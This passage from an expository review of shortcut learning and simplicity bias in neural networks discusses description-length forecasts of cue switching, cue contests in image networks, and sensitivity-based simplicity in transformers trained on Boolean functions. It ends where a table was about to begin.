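Scenario B split the images evenly between the environments, so colour alone did not predict the label. The experimenters flipped 15% of the labels, which limited a network using only the digit to 85% accuracy. Encoding the labels from the digit therefore took 0.61 bits per example. The experimenters chose the colours after flipping the labels, so a network that recognised the environment from the watermark could combine this with the colour to get every label right, including the flipped ones. To do so, it had to learn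 100 patterns, 50 for each environment. The theory predicted that networks would follow the digit in medium-sized data sets and the watermark in large ones.

Reliance on a cue was measured by how far accuracy fell when that cue was shuffled across the test images. The observed switch was the data size at which the drop for one cue overtook the drop for the other. In both scenarios, the networks switched in the predicted order and close to the predicted data size. But the theory predicts an abrupt switch, and the networks changed gradually. Near the switch they probably combined the two cues, which the theory leaves out because each of its candidate rules uses only one kind of cue.

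The experimenters then varied the reliability of the colour and the digit, as well as the number of watermark patterns. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The plotted points also lie close to the line where prediction equals observation, which the correlation alone does not show, because it would be just as high if every prediction were twice the true value.

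The paper contradicts itself on the effect of complexity. According to its text, a larger bank of watermarks delays the switch from the digit to the watermark, but according to the caption of the corresponding plot, the switch comes earlier. The text must be right about the theory, because the watermark is the later rule, so its description length is C₂, and raising C₂ raises N. In the invented example above, increasing the complex rule's description length from 500 to 800 bits moves the switch from 1,800 to 3,000 examples. The caption also reports that the observed points lie near the line of equality, which implies that the real networks switched later too. The switch would have come earlier if the experimenters had made the *first* cue more complex.

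### More data and unreliable cues

Describing a rule takes the same number of bits however many examples there are, while its errors add bits with every new example. Larger data sets therefore always shift the balance toward the rule that best predicts the training labels. The calculation ignores whether that rule will still work elsewhere. Suppose we add a watermark rule to the two invented rules, and that it takes 3,000 bits to describe and wastes no bits per example. The table gives the length of each message.

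| Examples | Colour (50 + 0.30N) | Digit (500 + 0.05N) | Watermark (3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 350 | 550 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,050 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 30,050 | 5,500 | 3,000 |

The network relies on the digit when it has between 1,800 and 50,000 training examples. Adding data below that range helps remove the colour shortcut. Beyond 50,000 examples, the network switches to the watermark, a more complex cue that will fail if the watermarks change. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can therefore act as regularisation. The safe range can be narrow or absent, though. If the watermark rule took only 550 bits to describe, the network would switch directly from colour to the watermark at about 1,670 examples.

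*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The transformers could memorise their training tasks or learn a simpler strategy that also worked on new tasks. With few distinct training tasks, they moved from the general strategy toward memorising as training went on, so more training can make a network less general even when no one has planted a shortcut. Wider networks moved further toward memorising, and the paper's model accounts for this by penalising complexity less in them.

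### Costs measured in isolation

The weakest assumption in the theory is that a rule is equally hard to learn whether or not another cue is present. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a case where this assumption fails. Each input is a list of d values, all 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, and the third value is a shortcut. Without the shortcut, a two-layer network can learn the true rule from roughly d examples times a power of log d. They prove that a strong enough shortcut prevents this. If counterexamples to the shortcut become rare fast enough as d grows, a network trained on about that many examples gets nearly every counterexample wrong.

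Their theorem and the crossover formula both predict a late switch when counterexamples are rare, so the theorem does not refute the formula. But the theorem also shows that the shortcut's growth suppresses learning of the true rule, an interaction the formula omits. They have preliminary evidence that, when the counterexample rate stays constant, the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut in a separate group of units. A theory that selects only the rule with the shortest description cannot account for that outcome.

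*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) presents a harder case for the theory. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers on 16,384 sequences of five whole numbers. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They counted a model as having learned the true rule if it reached 100% accuracy on sequences where the shortcut was always wrong.

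| Transformer | Shortcut right 50% of the time | Shortcut right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 10 of 30 runs | 0 of 30 runs |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

At 50% the shortcut carries no information, so using it instead of the sum wastes one bit per example. At 90% it wastes only 0.47 bits, so by the formula a network should need about twice as much data to switch to the sum. The direction of that prediction was right for the one-layer transformers but wrong for the two-layer ones, which needed less data at 90%. An experimenter who shuffled the shortcut to measure how hard the sum rule is to learn would also be creating the 50% condition. For the two-layer transformers, that measurement would suggest that 16,384 examples are too few to learn the rule at all, yet most runs learned it from that many examples when the shortcut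 was reliable.

Chou and Hoang suggest that the reliable shortcut helps because the examples it gets right soon stop contributing much gradient. By the end of training at 90%, the counterexamples produced about 17 times as much gradient as the other examples in the two-layer transformers. They produced about 9 times as much in the one-layer transformers, which never learned the rule, so the imbalance alone cannot be enough. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational. Whatever the mechanism, a prediction based on the description length of only one cue would have been wrong here.

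The successful forecasts come from one type of small network and one family of digit images, whose cues the experimenters could switch on and off separately. Even there, each point on a learning curve required training new networks from scratch. To measure the description length of the code rule, the engineer with Spanish code and English prose would have to shuffle language across her passages, which means finding or writing English code and Spanish prose. With those passages, she could run a conflict test directly instead.

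The forecast could still save her effort if the shortcut were very reliable. In the invented learning curve, the digit network stops improving after 800 examples. If colour were right 99% of the time, the predicted switch would come at about 3,000 examples, well beyond the largest data set needed for the measurement.

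## Contests between cues in image networks

The description-length forecasts need a separate measurement for every cue. In an older kind of experiment, which makes no forecasts, researchers put several cues into the same images, train a network and record which cue it uses. The main experiments of this kind date from 2019 to 2023 and used networks that are small by current standards. Work from 2026 has mostly repeated or reinterpreted them.

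### Dots against symbols

*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (Wolnitza and Dellen, 2019) used black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels in three classes. Every image contained two cues of 27 pixels each. The low-level cue was a scatter of dots, spread evenly in one class, gathered in the centre in another and in the corner in the third. The abstract cue was three small symbols at random positions: one plus and two crosses, two pluses and one cross, or three pluses. Fully connected networks learned from 22,500 such images. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs for networks with one hidden layer of 100 units, where guessing would score 33%.

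| Training images | Test: both cues | Test: symbols only | Test: dots only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 97.5% | 33.3% | 96.2% |
| Symbols only | 67.9% | 100% | 38.7% |
| Dots only | 79.2% | 33.5% | 99.3% |
| Both cues, 23% of dot patterns wrong | 96.3% | 85.0% | 77.4% |

Networks trained on both cues learned the dots but scored no better than chance on the symbols. This may be because the dots were faster to learn. Networks trained on one cue alone needed about 95 passes through the data to learn the dots and about 849 to learn the symbols. Wolnitza and Dellen use this training time as their measure of a cue's complexity. Reliability can't explain the result, because the symbols were the slightly better cue when each was alone.

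Removing a cue is an imperfect test because it leaves an image with half as many lit pixels as the network saw in training. Just adding dots beside the symbols lowered the accuracy of networks trained on symbols from 100% to 67.9%. A conflict test is more convincing. When 23% of the dot patterns in the test images came from the wrong class, networks trained on both cues scored 75.6%, about what they would score by following the dots alone.

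Adding the same wrong patterns to the training set made the networks use both cues. Their accuracy on mixed images of this kind was 87.1%, compared with the 100% they would have reached by switching fully to the symbols. Training stopped after about 70 passes on average, and the networks may have needed longer to learn the symbols.

### Cues that an untrained network already carries

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tried to predict before training which cue a network would probably learn. Each image showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. They used two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. To find out which cues a network represented, they trained a decoder, a linear classifier that predicts the colour, shape or texture from the activity of the network's upper layers.

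Even when the networks had random weights, all three cues could be decoded from both of them with accuracy well above the chance level of one in seven. Colour was the easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. Hermann and Lampinen next trained networks on images in which two cues were perfectly confounded. Afterwards colour was much easier to decode than shape, and shape much easier than texture. Decoding from the untrained networks had therefore predicted which cue in each pair would be easier to decode after training, although there were only two pairs.

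They also tested cues that differed in reliability, on strings of 32 bits. A single linear layer could read the easy cue from the first 16 bits. The hard cue, in the other 16, required XOR, which checks whether two values differ. The hard cue agreed with the label 90% of the time. In some cases the easy cue suppressed the hard one even though the easy cue was less predictive. The networks had only 256 training examples, and with so few, the description-length account would also predict a preference for the easy cue.

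The order of colour, shape and texture is specific to these pictures. Hermann and colleagues note that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, tend to classify by texture rather than shape. Hermann and Lampinen used fine-grained textures, recognisable within a square of 10 by 10 pixels. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, ResNets followed shape although they had learned colour earlier. That study used simpler shapes and did not rotate them. Its researchers did not expect this to matter much, but it may have made shape easier to learn.

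### A digit beside a photograph

In the best-known contest, from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a small photograph in the other. Images in one class always paired a 0 with a car, and images in the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Shah and colleagues trained four convolutional networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) on 50,000 of these images.

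They then shuffled one half of the images at a time, so that it no longer matched the label. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs left accuracy the same and hardly changed the networks' numerical scores. The photographs were learnable, since GoogLeNet told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated the test and found accuracies of about 48% with shuffled digits and 99.9% with shuffled photographs. Adding a penalty that favours simple functions made no difference.

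A photograph differs from a digit in many ways, so Shah and colleagues also built cues whose complexity they could count. Each cue was a single number. For the simplest cue, one threshold separated the classes. For the others, the classes alternated in bands, or "slabs", so a cue with five slabs needed four thresholds. The networks relied on the one-threshold cue even when the data also contained 249 five-slab cues that each predicted the class perfectly.

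Networks still relied on the simple cue when it was less reliable than the others. In another data set, it could give the right label for at most 95% of examples, while every seven-slab cue was perfect. Fully connected networks scored 94–95% on new examples, but about 50% once the simple cue was shuffled. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not change this result. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple cue, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100%. With the simple cue present, the networks' accuracy on their training examples was 98% or more, which is higher than that cue allows, so they had presumably memorised many of the examples it gets wrong instead of learning the slabs.

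This result is harder for the description-length account to explain than the coloured digits were. The networks did not switch to the slabs, even though the slabs were learnable from the available data and saved bits on every new example. The account could still be right if the slab rules require too many bits at this data size and the networks would switch with a larger training set.

### "Not used" and "not learned"

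Shuffling shows which cues affect a network's output, but not whether the inner layers carry information about the photograph that the output doesn't use. This matters because, as LaBonte and Muthukumar point out, some remedies for shortcuts assume that the network has learned both cues and only weights them badly in its last layer. In that case, retraining the last layer could be enough. If the network has not learned the intended cue at all, retraining that layer cannot make the network use it.

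Shah and colleagues prove that the second description is right for a one-hidden-layer network and a simplified data set. The weights on a three-slab cue stay close to their random starting values, while the weights on the simple cue grow. Training can also remove information. When colour and shape were confounded, Hermann and Lampinen found shape harder to decode from two layers of the trained AlexNet than from the untrained one, although shape predicted the label perfectly. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proposes that networks "forget" their initial random features when simple ones suffice, and reports some evidence of this in a ResNet-18 trained on digits and photographs.

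In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a four-layer fully connected network on Shah and colleagues' task in the ordinary way. The network misclassified almost every image when the digit was replaced with one from the other class, but replacing the photograph had no effect. The first layer's top two singular vectors, the input patterns that its weights amplify most, were digit detectors with little signal in the half that held the photograph. So far, these results support the original claim.

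Yunis then blocked the directions that the network had used. After each round of training, Yunis stored the three strongest input directions of every weight matrix, reset the network and trained it again while removing the stored directions from its weights and updates. In later rounds the networks relied heavily on the photograph, and replacing it produced errors in more than 60% of cases. The network was therefore able to learn the photograph, even though it didn't do so in ordinary training.

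The evidence that networks encode the photograph without using it is weaker. A linear probe on the middle layers distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for five networks from early rounds and 69.3% for five from late rounds, where chance is 50%. Yunis warns that both figures are probably too high, because the probe had nearly as much capacity as the original network. The uncertainty on the later figure (3.9 points) is also almost as large as the difference between the two.

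Even if the 65.1% figure is accurate, it may not result from learning. Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks showed that random weights pass on some information about their input, and only a comparison with an untrained copy of this network could separate what it learned from what it started with. The original claim therefore still holds for the output. For the inner layers, the safest reading is that they contain a faint trace of the photograph, and that the origin of this trace is unknown.

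### Four equally valid cues

In most of these contests, one cue was at least slightly more reliable. Scimeca and colleagues designed a test in which all the cues were equally reliable. They used images of simple objects on a black background, from a collection called DSprites, that varied in colour, shape, scale and orientation. Each cue had three values, which gives 81 combinations, but the training set contained only the three in which all four cues corresponded to the same label.

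They trained three kinds of network from ten random starts each: a fully connected network with five hidden layers, a 20-layer ResNet, and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and computes how each patch should use information from the others. All three followed colour, with close to 100% accuracy under the colour labels. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% under the labels for the other cues, exactly what a rule based only on colour would give. The ResNet also relied somewhat on scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was no longer a valid cue, the networks followed scale instead.

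Results varied little between random starts, so chance had little effect on which cue a network learned when the cues were this unequal. Very different architectures also learned the same cue from these images, which they did not do with the stars and moons.

Photographs of faces gave a less extreme result. The cues were ethnicity, gender and age, with two values each, and all three architectures preferred them in that order. No single cue accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on the training combinations, and Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks had found another, unlabelled cue. The networks may instead have combined the three labelled cues. A network that took a majority vote of them would classify every training combination correctly and agree with each cue on 75% of the full grid.

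To explain the ranking, Scimeca and colleagues used the volume argument of Valle Pérez and colleagues. Nobody can directly measure how much of the parameter space each cue's solutions fill, so they used two substitutes, both with the ResNet. For the first, they trained a network on the full grid with labels for one cue, such as orientation, so that it followed that cue. They then shifted its parameters by a random step, retrained it on the confounded images and recorded how large the step had to be before the network stopped following the cue. Networks that followed colour withstood the largest steps, while the others drifted toward colour as the steps grew.

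The second substitute was a path through parameter space from a network that followed colour to one that followed orientation. Every network along the path classified the confounded images correctly. Most of them followed colour, and the preference switched abruptly to orientation only near the end of the path.

They also estimated each cue's complexity by training ResNets of different sizes on its labels and finding the smallest with less than 1% training error.

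| Cue | Rank in the contest | Parameters needed | Rank by size of step withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1,200 | 1 |
| Scale | 2 | 4,600 | 3 |
| Shape | 3 | 17,600 | 2 |
| Orientation | 4 | more than 273,000 | 4 |

Complexity puts all four cues in the right order, which a random ordering would do one time in 24. The step sizes put scale and shape in the wrong order. This is a problem for the explanation, according to which complexity affects the outcome through volume. However, step size is a rough proxy for volume. If the region around a solution were a ball in 273,000 dimensions, increasing its radius by 0.1% would multiply its volume by about 10^118.

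The complexity measure also depends on the network, since it counts the parameters a ResNet needs. A fully connected network might need a different number to recognise a shape that can appear anywhere in the image. The ranking supports using the training data, together with a measurement on one kind of network, to predict which cue will be learned. It also suggests that the measurement may apply to other kinds of network.

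### Predictivity and availability varied separately

Scimeca and colleagues held reliability constant, while Hermann and colleagues varied both reliability and availability to find out how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. They argue that "strength" in the theory of gradient starvation mixes the two, and they built data in which each can be varied separately.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut cue and z_c for the intended cue. The numbers come from bell curves centred on yμ_s and yμ_c, with a variance of 1. A cue predicts the label by the sign of its number, with a predictivity of 90% if μ is 1.28 and 85% if it is 1.04. The network receives 100 input values:

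x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random unit vectors. Raising α_s makes the shortcut account for more of the variation in the input but leaves its relation to the label unchanged. Hermann and colleagues call this amplification, which stands for properties like brightness or the repetition of a cue. Their other control, nesting, passes a cue through several layers of a random network before adding it to the input, so the learner has to undo those layers to recover the cue.

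An ideal classifier would also use the shortcut to some extent, since it carries information. Counting every use of it as bias would therefore be unfair. To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues put a regular grid of 900 pairs of z_s and z_c through the network. For each cue, they take the share of positive answers where the cue is positive, minus the share where it is negative, and ignore the sign of the result. Reliance is this figure for the shortcut minus the figure for the intended cue. It is 1 for a network that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the intended cue and 0 for one that uses both equally. Then

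shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier.

The baseline strongly affects the shortcut bias. In the main experiments, the two numbers had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. With predictivities of 85% and 90%, the best linear rule gives the shortcut about 0.4 times the weight of the intended cue, so its reliance is about −0.67. A network that used both cues equally would look neutral, with a reliance of 0, but would have a shortcut bias of 0.67.

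The standard network had eight layers of 128 units and learned from 3,200 examples. When both cues were 90% predictive, it preferred the more amplified one. With enough amplification, it preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias in a test with 64-fold amplification and predictivities of 85% and 90%. Nesting had a similar effect, with the networks preferring a cue that took fewer layers to undo. All these networks minimised squared error, so the vanishing gradients of cross-entropy cannot be the only source of the preference.

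Networks with linear units were almost unbiased, while those with ReLU or tanh units were clearly biased, even with a single hidden layer. The linear two-cue regression described earlier followed the larger cue, but its cues always varied together. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the cues vary partly independently within each class, so the examples are enough to determine how much each cue contributes, and a well-fitted linear model can cancel a difference in scale by adjusting its weights.

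### The kernel explanation

To explain the role of nonlinearity, Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel of a very wide two-layer network. They assumed that the cues vary little within each class and replaced the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. They then rescaled one cue slightly and calculated how much this changed the pattern of the network's outputs. If the pattern is more sensitive to the more available cue, the network is biased toward that cue.

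In a linear network, the kernel has only one output pattern. Rescaling a cue changes the size of the outputs but not their pattern, so the sensitivities are equal and the network is unbiased in the theorem's sense. The network can still treat the cues unequally when they conflict, because each cue contributes to the linear solution in proportion to α²μ², as in the two-cue regression.

The approximate ReLU kernel has two patterns, and rescaling a cue changes the mixture. The difference between the two sensitivities then has the same sign as

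α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c².

The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product of α and μ. If the shortcut is 85% predictive and the intended cue 90%, the network should be more sensitive to the shortcut once its amplification is 1.24 times that of the intended cue. This figure is only a rough guide, because the proof assumes so little variation within the classes that both cues would be almost perfectly predictive, and because the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure. The theory therefore can't be used to predict the size of the bias, only its direction.

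### From coloured discs to natural photographs

In images, one way to amplify a cue is to enlarge the area it covers. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues. The shortcut bias grew as the circle became larger. With a circle four times the area of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour was the less predictive cue.

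Brightness has a similar effect, but the optimiser matters too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a misleading pixel to handwritten digits and compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that makes a network learn different features at more equal rates. When the pixel was faint, the network trained with ordinary descent learned mainly the digit, and so did better than the one trained with Muon. When the pixel was bright, it learned mainly the pixel and did worse. Muon does not always get a network to use the weaker cue. Yunis tried it on the digits and photographs, and the network still did not use the photograph.

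Hermann and colleagues tested natural images with Waterbirds, a data set of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird matched the label in 99% of the training images. As the background became more predictive of the label, accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted fell much more steeply than it would for an ideal classifier. They found the same pattern in celebrity photographs, where the network had to predict the label "attractive" and smiling was the other cue.

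This shows only that predictivity does not fully explain the networks' behaviour. To test whether availability explains the rest, the researchers changed the images in ways they expected to make the backgrounds less available. They enlarged the bird, removed patches of background, turned the background grey, blurred it or added noise. These changes generally raised accuracy on the conflict images, as the networks relied more on the bird.

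A ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet was also sensitive to the changes, though only its last layer learned the new task. Its earlier layers were fixed, so the training could not have created or erased any information about birds or backgrounds. Availability therefore affected which cue this network used rather than which it learned.

Networks also favor coarse content in natural textures. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that ResNet-50 networks relied on a few low-frequency components of the images, and did so across random starts. Networks trained on images without those components could learn from a larger number of high-frequency ones. Fine detail can also affect how available a cue is. Blurring the Waterbirds backgrounds removed only fine detail, and the networks then relied on the backgrounds less.

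### What image rankings can say about text

The ranking of colour, scale, shape and orientation cannot be applied to text, because these cues have no direct counterparts there. The reasons behind the ranking might still apply. A cue that appears in many words resembles one that covers many pixels, and a cue that depends on a combination of words resembles a nested cue. But these are analogies, and the image results depend partly on properties specific to images.

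*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) examined two such properties: objects can appear anywhere in a picture, and coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones. Simple image networks first learned from the strengths of the waves, which reflect correlations between pairs of pixels, and only later from the waves' alignment, which encodes edges. The natural imbalance between coarse and fine waves could greatly speed up the learning of edges, even when it did not help distinguish the classes. A property of images that is unrelated to the label can thus change how soon a network learns a cue, though text has no such spectrum of light and dark.

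Image networks and language models learn in a somewhat similar order. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training dynamics, cites evidence that image networks learn the average of each class before correlations and more complex statistics, and that language models learn early on to predict a word from the one before it. It also raises the possibility that the underlying bias favours frequent patterns rather than simple ones, since simple patterns may just be more common, either in nature or because of how people collect data.

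The contest between four cues does not rule this out. Each colour appeared in as many images as each orientation, but colour was more frequent if one counts patches, because an object's colour is visible in every patch of its surface, while its orientation is visible only in the outline as a whole. The same problem arises with text. The engineer could not have predicted from the area each cue covers that the language cue would win, because brackets and indentation appear throughout the code, as does her Spanish in comments and variable names.

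## Transformers trained on logical functions of bits

A string of bits is a very simple kind of text, with only two symbols. If the string is short, a researcher can list every possible input and calculate exactly where two rules differ, which is impossible with photographs or prose. Most experiments on bit strings give a transformer one useful rule and test whether the transformer learns it. These experiments show which rules transformers learn easily, but only a few others put rules in direct competition to test which cue a transformer learns when several would work.

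### Sensitivity

The usual measure of simplicity in this work is sensitivity. For a function f of n bits,

s(f) = (1/2^n) × Σ_x (number of positions i at which flipping bit i of x changes f(x)),

where the sum runs over all 2^n inputs x. Take two functions of three bits. Parity is 1 if the number of ones is odd, and AND is 1 only if all three bits are 1. The table counts the flips that change each function.

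| Input | Parity | AND |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 0 |
| 001, 010, 100 | 3 each | 0 each |
| 011, 101, 110 | 3 each | 1 each |
| 111 | 3 | 3 |
| Average over the eight inputs | 24/8 = 3 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

Before normalization, a function that copies the first bit scores 1. Dividing the score by the string length n puts strings of different lengths on a common scale from 0 to 1. On this scale, parity scores 1, AND scores 0.25, and a function with random outputs scores about 0.5.

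A function with low sensitivity is simple in the sense that a few bits usually determine its output. It also has a shallow decision tree (a short series of questions about single bits) and consists mostly of low-frequency components. Such a function has a short program too, but a function with a short program can have high sensitivity. The parity of 40 bits, for example, takes one line of code but has a sensitivity of 40, the highest possible. A bias toward short programs would therefore favor parity, while a bias toward low sensitivity would disfavor it.

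### Transformers and recurrent networks

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with recurrent networks, mainly LSTMs, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. They began with untrained networks, as Valle Pérez and colleagues had. When they drew the weights from a wide range, most transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity, while the LSTMs' functions had a range of much higher sensitivities. With the smaller starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

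How often a network computes parity depends greatly on its architecture. There are 2^32 functions of five bits, so a function drawn at random would be parity less than once in two billion draws. Among ten million small LSTMs with random weights, about one in 30,000 computed parity, but none of ten million transformers did.

To test whether the difference persists after training, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Because the labels followed no rule, any regularity in the learned function came from the network. Both started with functions of low sensitivity and learned more sensitive ones as they fitted more labels. Once both had fitted all the labels, the transformers' functions were less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

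The researchers then used labels that followed a rule. LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers struggled. When the label was the parity of four particular bits among the 40, transformers generalised, but LSTMs fitted all 30,000 training examples and stayed near chance on new ones. Transformers still learned the four-bit rule perfectly when 5–20% of the training labels were wrong. They also learned ten random functions, each depending on 5 of 50 bits, with 10% of the labels wrong. LSTMs stayed below 75% accuracy on these functions.

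These results match the bias, since the four-bit parity has a sensitivity of 4 and the full parity one of 40. But Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the bias does not directly explain why transformers succeed at sparse parity. There are 91,390 ways to choose four bits from 40, and a preference for insensitive functions does not identify the right four. Transformers could learn the rule from 2,500 examples but overfitted in every run with 1,000. They did not generalise well when the rule was the parity of 5 bits among 100, although they learned majorities of 5 bits in strings of up to 200. Each of these tasks had only one cue, so the alternative to learning the rule was memorising the examples, not following another cue.

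### Images and sentences

*Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) extended the measure to images and text by adding random noise to one patch of an image, or to the numbers that represent one word, and counting how often the prediction changed. The table gives average rates for networks trained from scratch.

| Task | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
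| Small photographs in ten classes | 0.001 and 0.005 | ResNet-18 0.083; ConvMixer 0.083; DenseNet-121 0.367 |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.010 | convolutional 0.045; fully connected 0.051 and 0.056 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

The image networks had similar training accuracies, so the transformers were not less sensitive simply because they had learned less. ConvMixer also cuts the image into patches, but it uses convolutions where a transformer uses attention. Its high sensitivity score suggests that cutting images into patches does not cause the transformers' lower sensitivity.

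ResNet-18 was about 17 times as sensitive as one of the transformers to noise in single patches, but only about twice as sensitive to weaker noise over the whole image. Vasudeva and colleagues prefer the patch measure partly because it separates the architectures more clearly, but this means choosing the measure by its result. The evidence from language is also mixed. On two collections of texts labelled by sentiment, Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find that transformers were less sensitive than LSTMs. The two groups used different tasks, which could explain the disagreement. How they disturbed the words is a less likely explanation, because one of Bhattamishra and colleagues' measures also added random noise to the numbers that represent a word.

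Vasudeva and colleagues trained a model with a single attention layer on artificial sequences in which they had planted two cues, whereas the photographs and sentences above had no planted cues. One cue was a special token, with one version for each label. The other was a majority vote among common tokens, some of which leaned toward one label and some toward the other. Each cue predicted the correct label for every training sequence.

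In one setting, each sequence had three copies of the special token, and the vote was 3 to 2. Changing one token could change the result of the vote but could not remove all three copies, so following the special token was the less sensitive rule. Another setting had one special token and a vote of 12 to 5, so following the vote was the less sensitive rule. In the conflict test, the researchers replaced the special tokens with those of the other label. Accuracy fell to zero in the first setting and stayed high in the second. The model followed the less sensitive rule in all six settings they tried.

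The two cues do compete here, but repetition could explain most of the outcome. In a linear model that only counts tokens, after one small training step from zero, the special token's contribution to the output is proportional to the square of the number of copies. The vote's contribution is proportional to the square of its margin, divided by the number of common tokens that lean each way. These values are 9 for the special token and 1/16 for the vote in the first setting, and 1 and 2.45 in the second. The linear model would follow the same cue as the attention model in five of the six settings and would be undecided in the last. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the less sensitive cue was usually also the more amplified one.

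### Rules learned from noisy inputs

This problem doesn't arise when two rules depend on the same bits, and noise is one way to make such rules compete. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from a clean string, flipped each bit of the string with probability p, and trained the network on the noisy string with the original label. They then tested the network on clean strings to see whether it had learned the original rule.

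Noise can change which rule is best. Suppose the label is the AND of three bits, and noise flips each bit with probability p = 0.3. If the noisy string is 111, the chance that the clean string was also 111 is only 0.7³, or 34%. It is therefore better to answer 0 every time, which is correct for 87.5% of noisy strings. AND is correct for only 83.6% of them, although it is correct for every clean string. The constant rule also has a lower sensitivity, 0 compared with 0.75 for AND.

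Peters and colleagues show that this is typical. For a random function of many bits, they estimate the average sensitivity of the best rule for noisy data as

(n/π) × arccos(2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)).

With no noise, this sensitivity equals n/2, the same as that of the random function. At p = 0.2, it falls to about 0.34n. Some functions become more sensitive instead, but none of the several million random functions the researchers checked did.

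Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions. An even number of flips leaves parity unchanged and is always more likely than an odd number, so no other rule predicts better from noisy strings than parity itself. Transformers did well on sparse versions of both functions. For majorities of three or five bits among 20 to 50, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. The parity of 4 bits out of 20 was harder. Many transformers failed to learn it even from clean strings, but some learned it from noisy ones, which LSTMs almost never did.

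Success on these two functions is a poor guide to success on others. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on 3,200 random functions, each depending on a few of ten bits, with noise rates up to 30%. The transformers reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, with little overfitting, but recovered the original function only when it was almost the same as the best rule for the noisy data. The experiment compares two rules, but it is not a fair test of simplicity bias because the simpler rule usually predicted the noisy data better. A learner with no preference for simple rules would also have chosen it. The effect also needs a lot of noise, since the original function was usually still the best rule at noise rates below about 10%.

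The researchers therefore searched for a function for which the best rule on noisy strings was simpler than the function itself but hardly more accurate. They found a label that is 1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are 1, with p set to 0.2. The best rule for noisy strings, calculated from the probabilities, outputs 1 when two, three or four of those bits are 1. It is right on 62.4% of noisy strings and has a sensitivity of 2.6, while the original rule is right on 62.0% and has a sensitivity of 3.5. Transformers moved toward the less sensitive rule. LSTMs learned neither rule because they memorised their training examples.

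Peters and colleagues then added a term to the loss. In the abstract they call it a penalty on high sensitivity, but their formula subtracts a multiple of the sensitivity from the loss, which penalises *low* sensitivity, and only this direction fits their argument. With the added term, transformers learned the original rule, but only within a narrow range of strengths. The term did not help with a four-bit majority at a noise rate of 0.32, where the simpler rule predicted the noisy strings much better. Simplicity bias could therefore decide between two almost equally predictive rules, but reversing it did not make up for a large difference in predictivity.

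### One parity cue at a time

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, built cues whose predictivity and availability can be set separately. Each cue has its own block of d bits. The label is the parity of a hidden half of the block, and the other half is irrelevant. To lower the cue's predictivity, Paren flips one of the hidden bits in a chosen share of the examples, so that the parity gives the wrong label. A larger block lowers the cue's availability by making the hidden half harder to find, since an 8-bit block has 70 possible halves and a 16-bit block has 12,870. The rule is still short, because about 14 bits of information are enough to specify the half even in the 16-bit block.

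Paren compared a small transformer with a fully connected network, first on one perfectly reliable cue. Both trained for 10,000 updates with 256 examples each. The fully connected network learned blocks of up to 16 bits from 8,000 training examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer also learned 16-bit blocks from 8,000 examples but did worse with more examples. When every example was new, it failed on blocks of 12 bits or more.

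The table shows the transformer's average accuracy on 18-bit blocks. In the scaled runs, Paren increased the number of updates with the size of the training set, so that each example appeared about 320 times.

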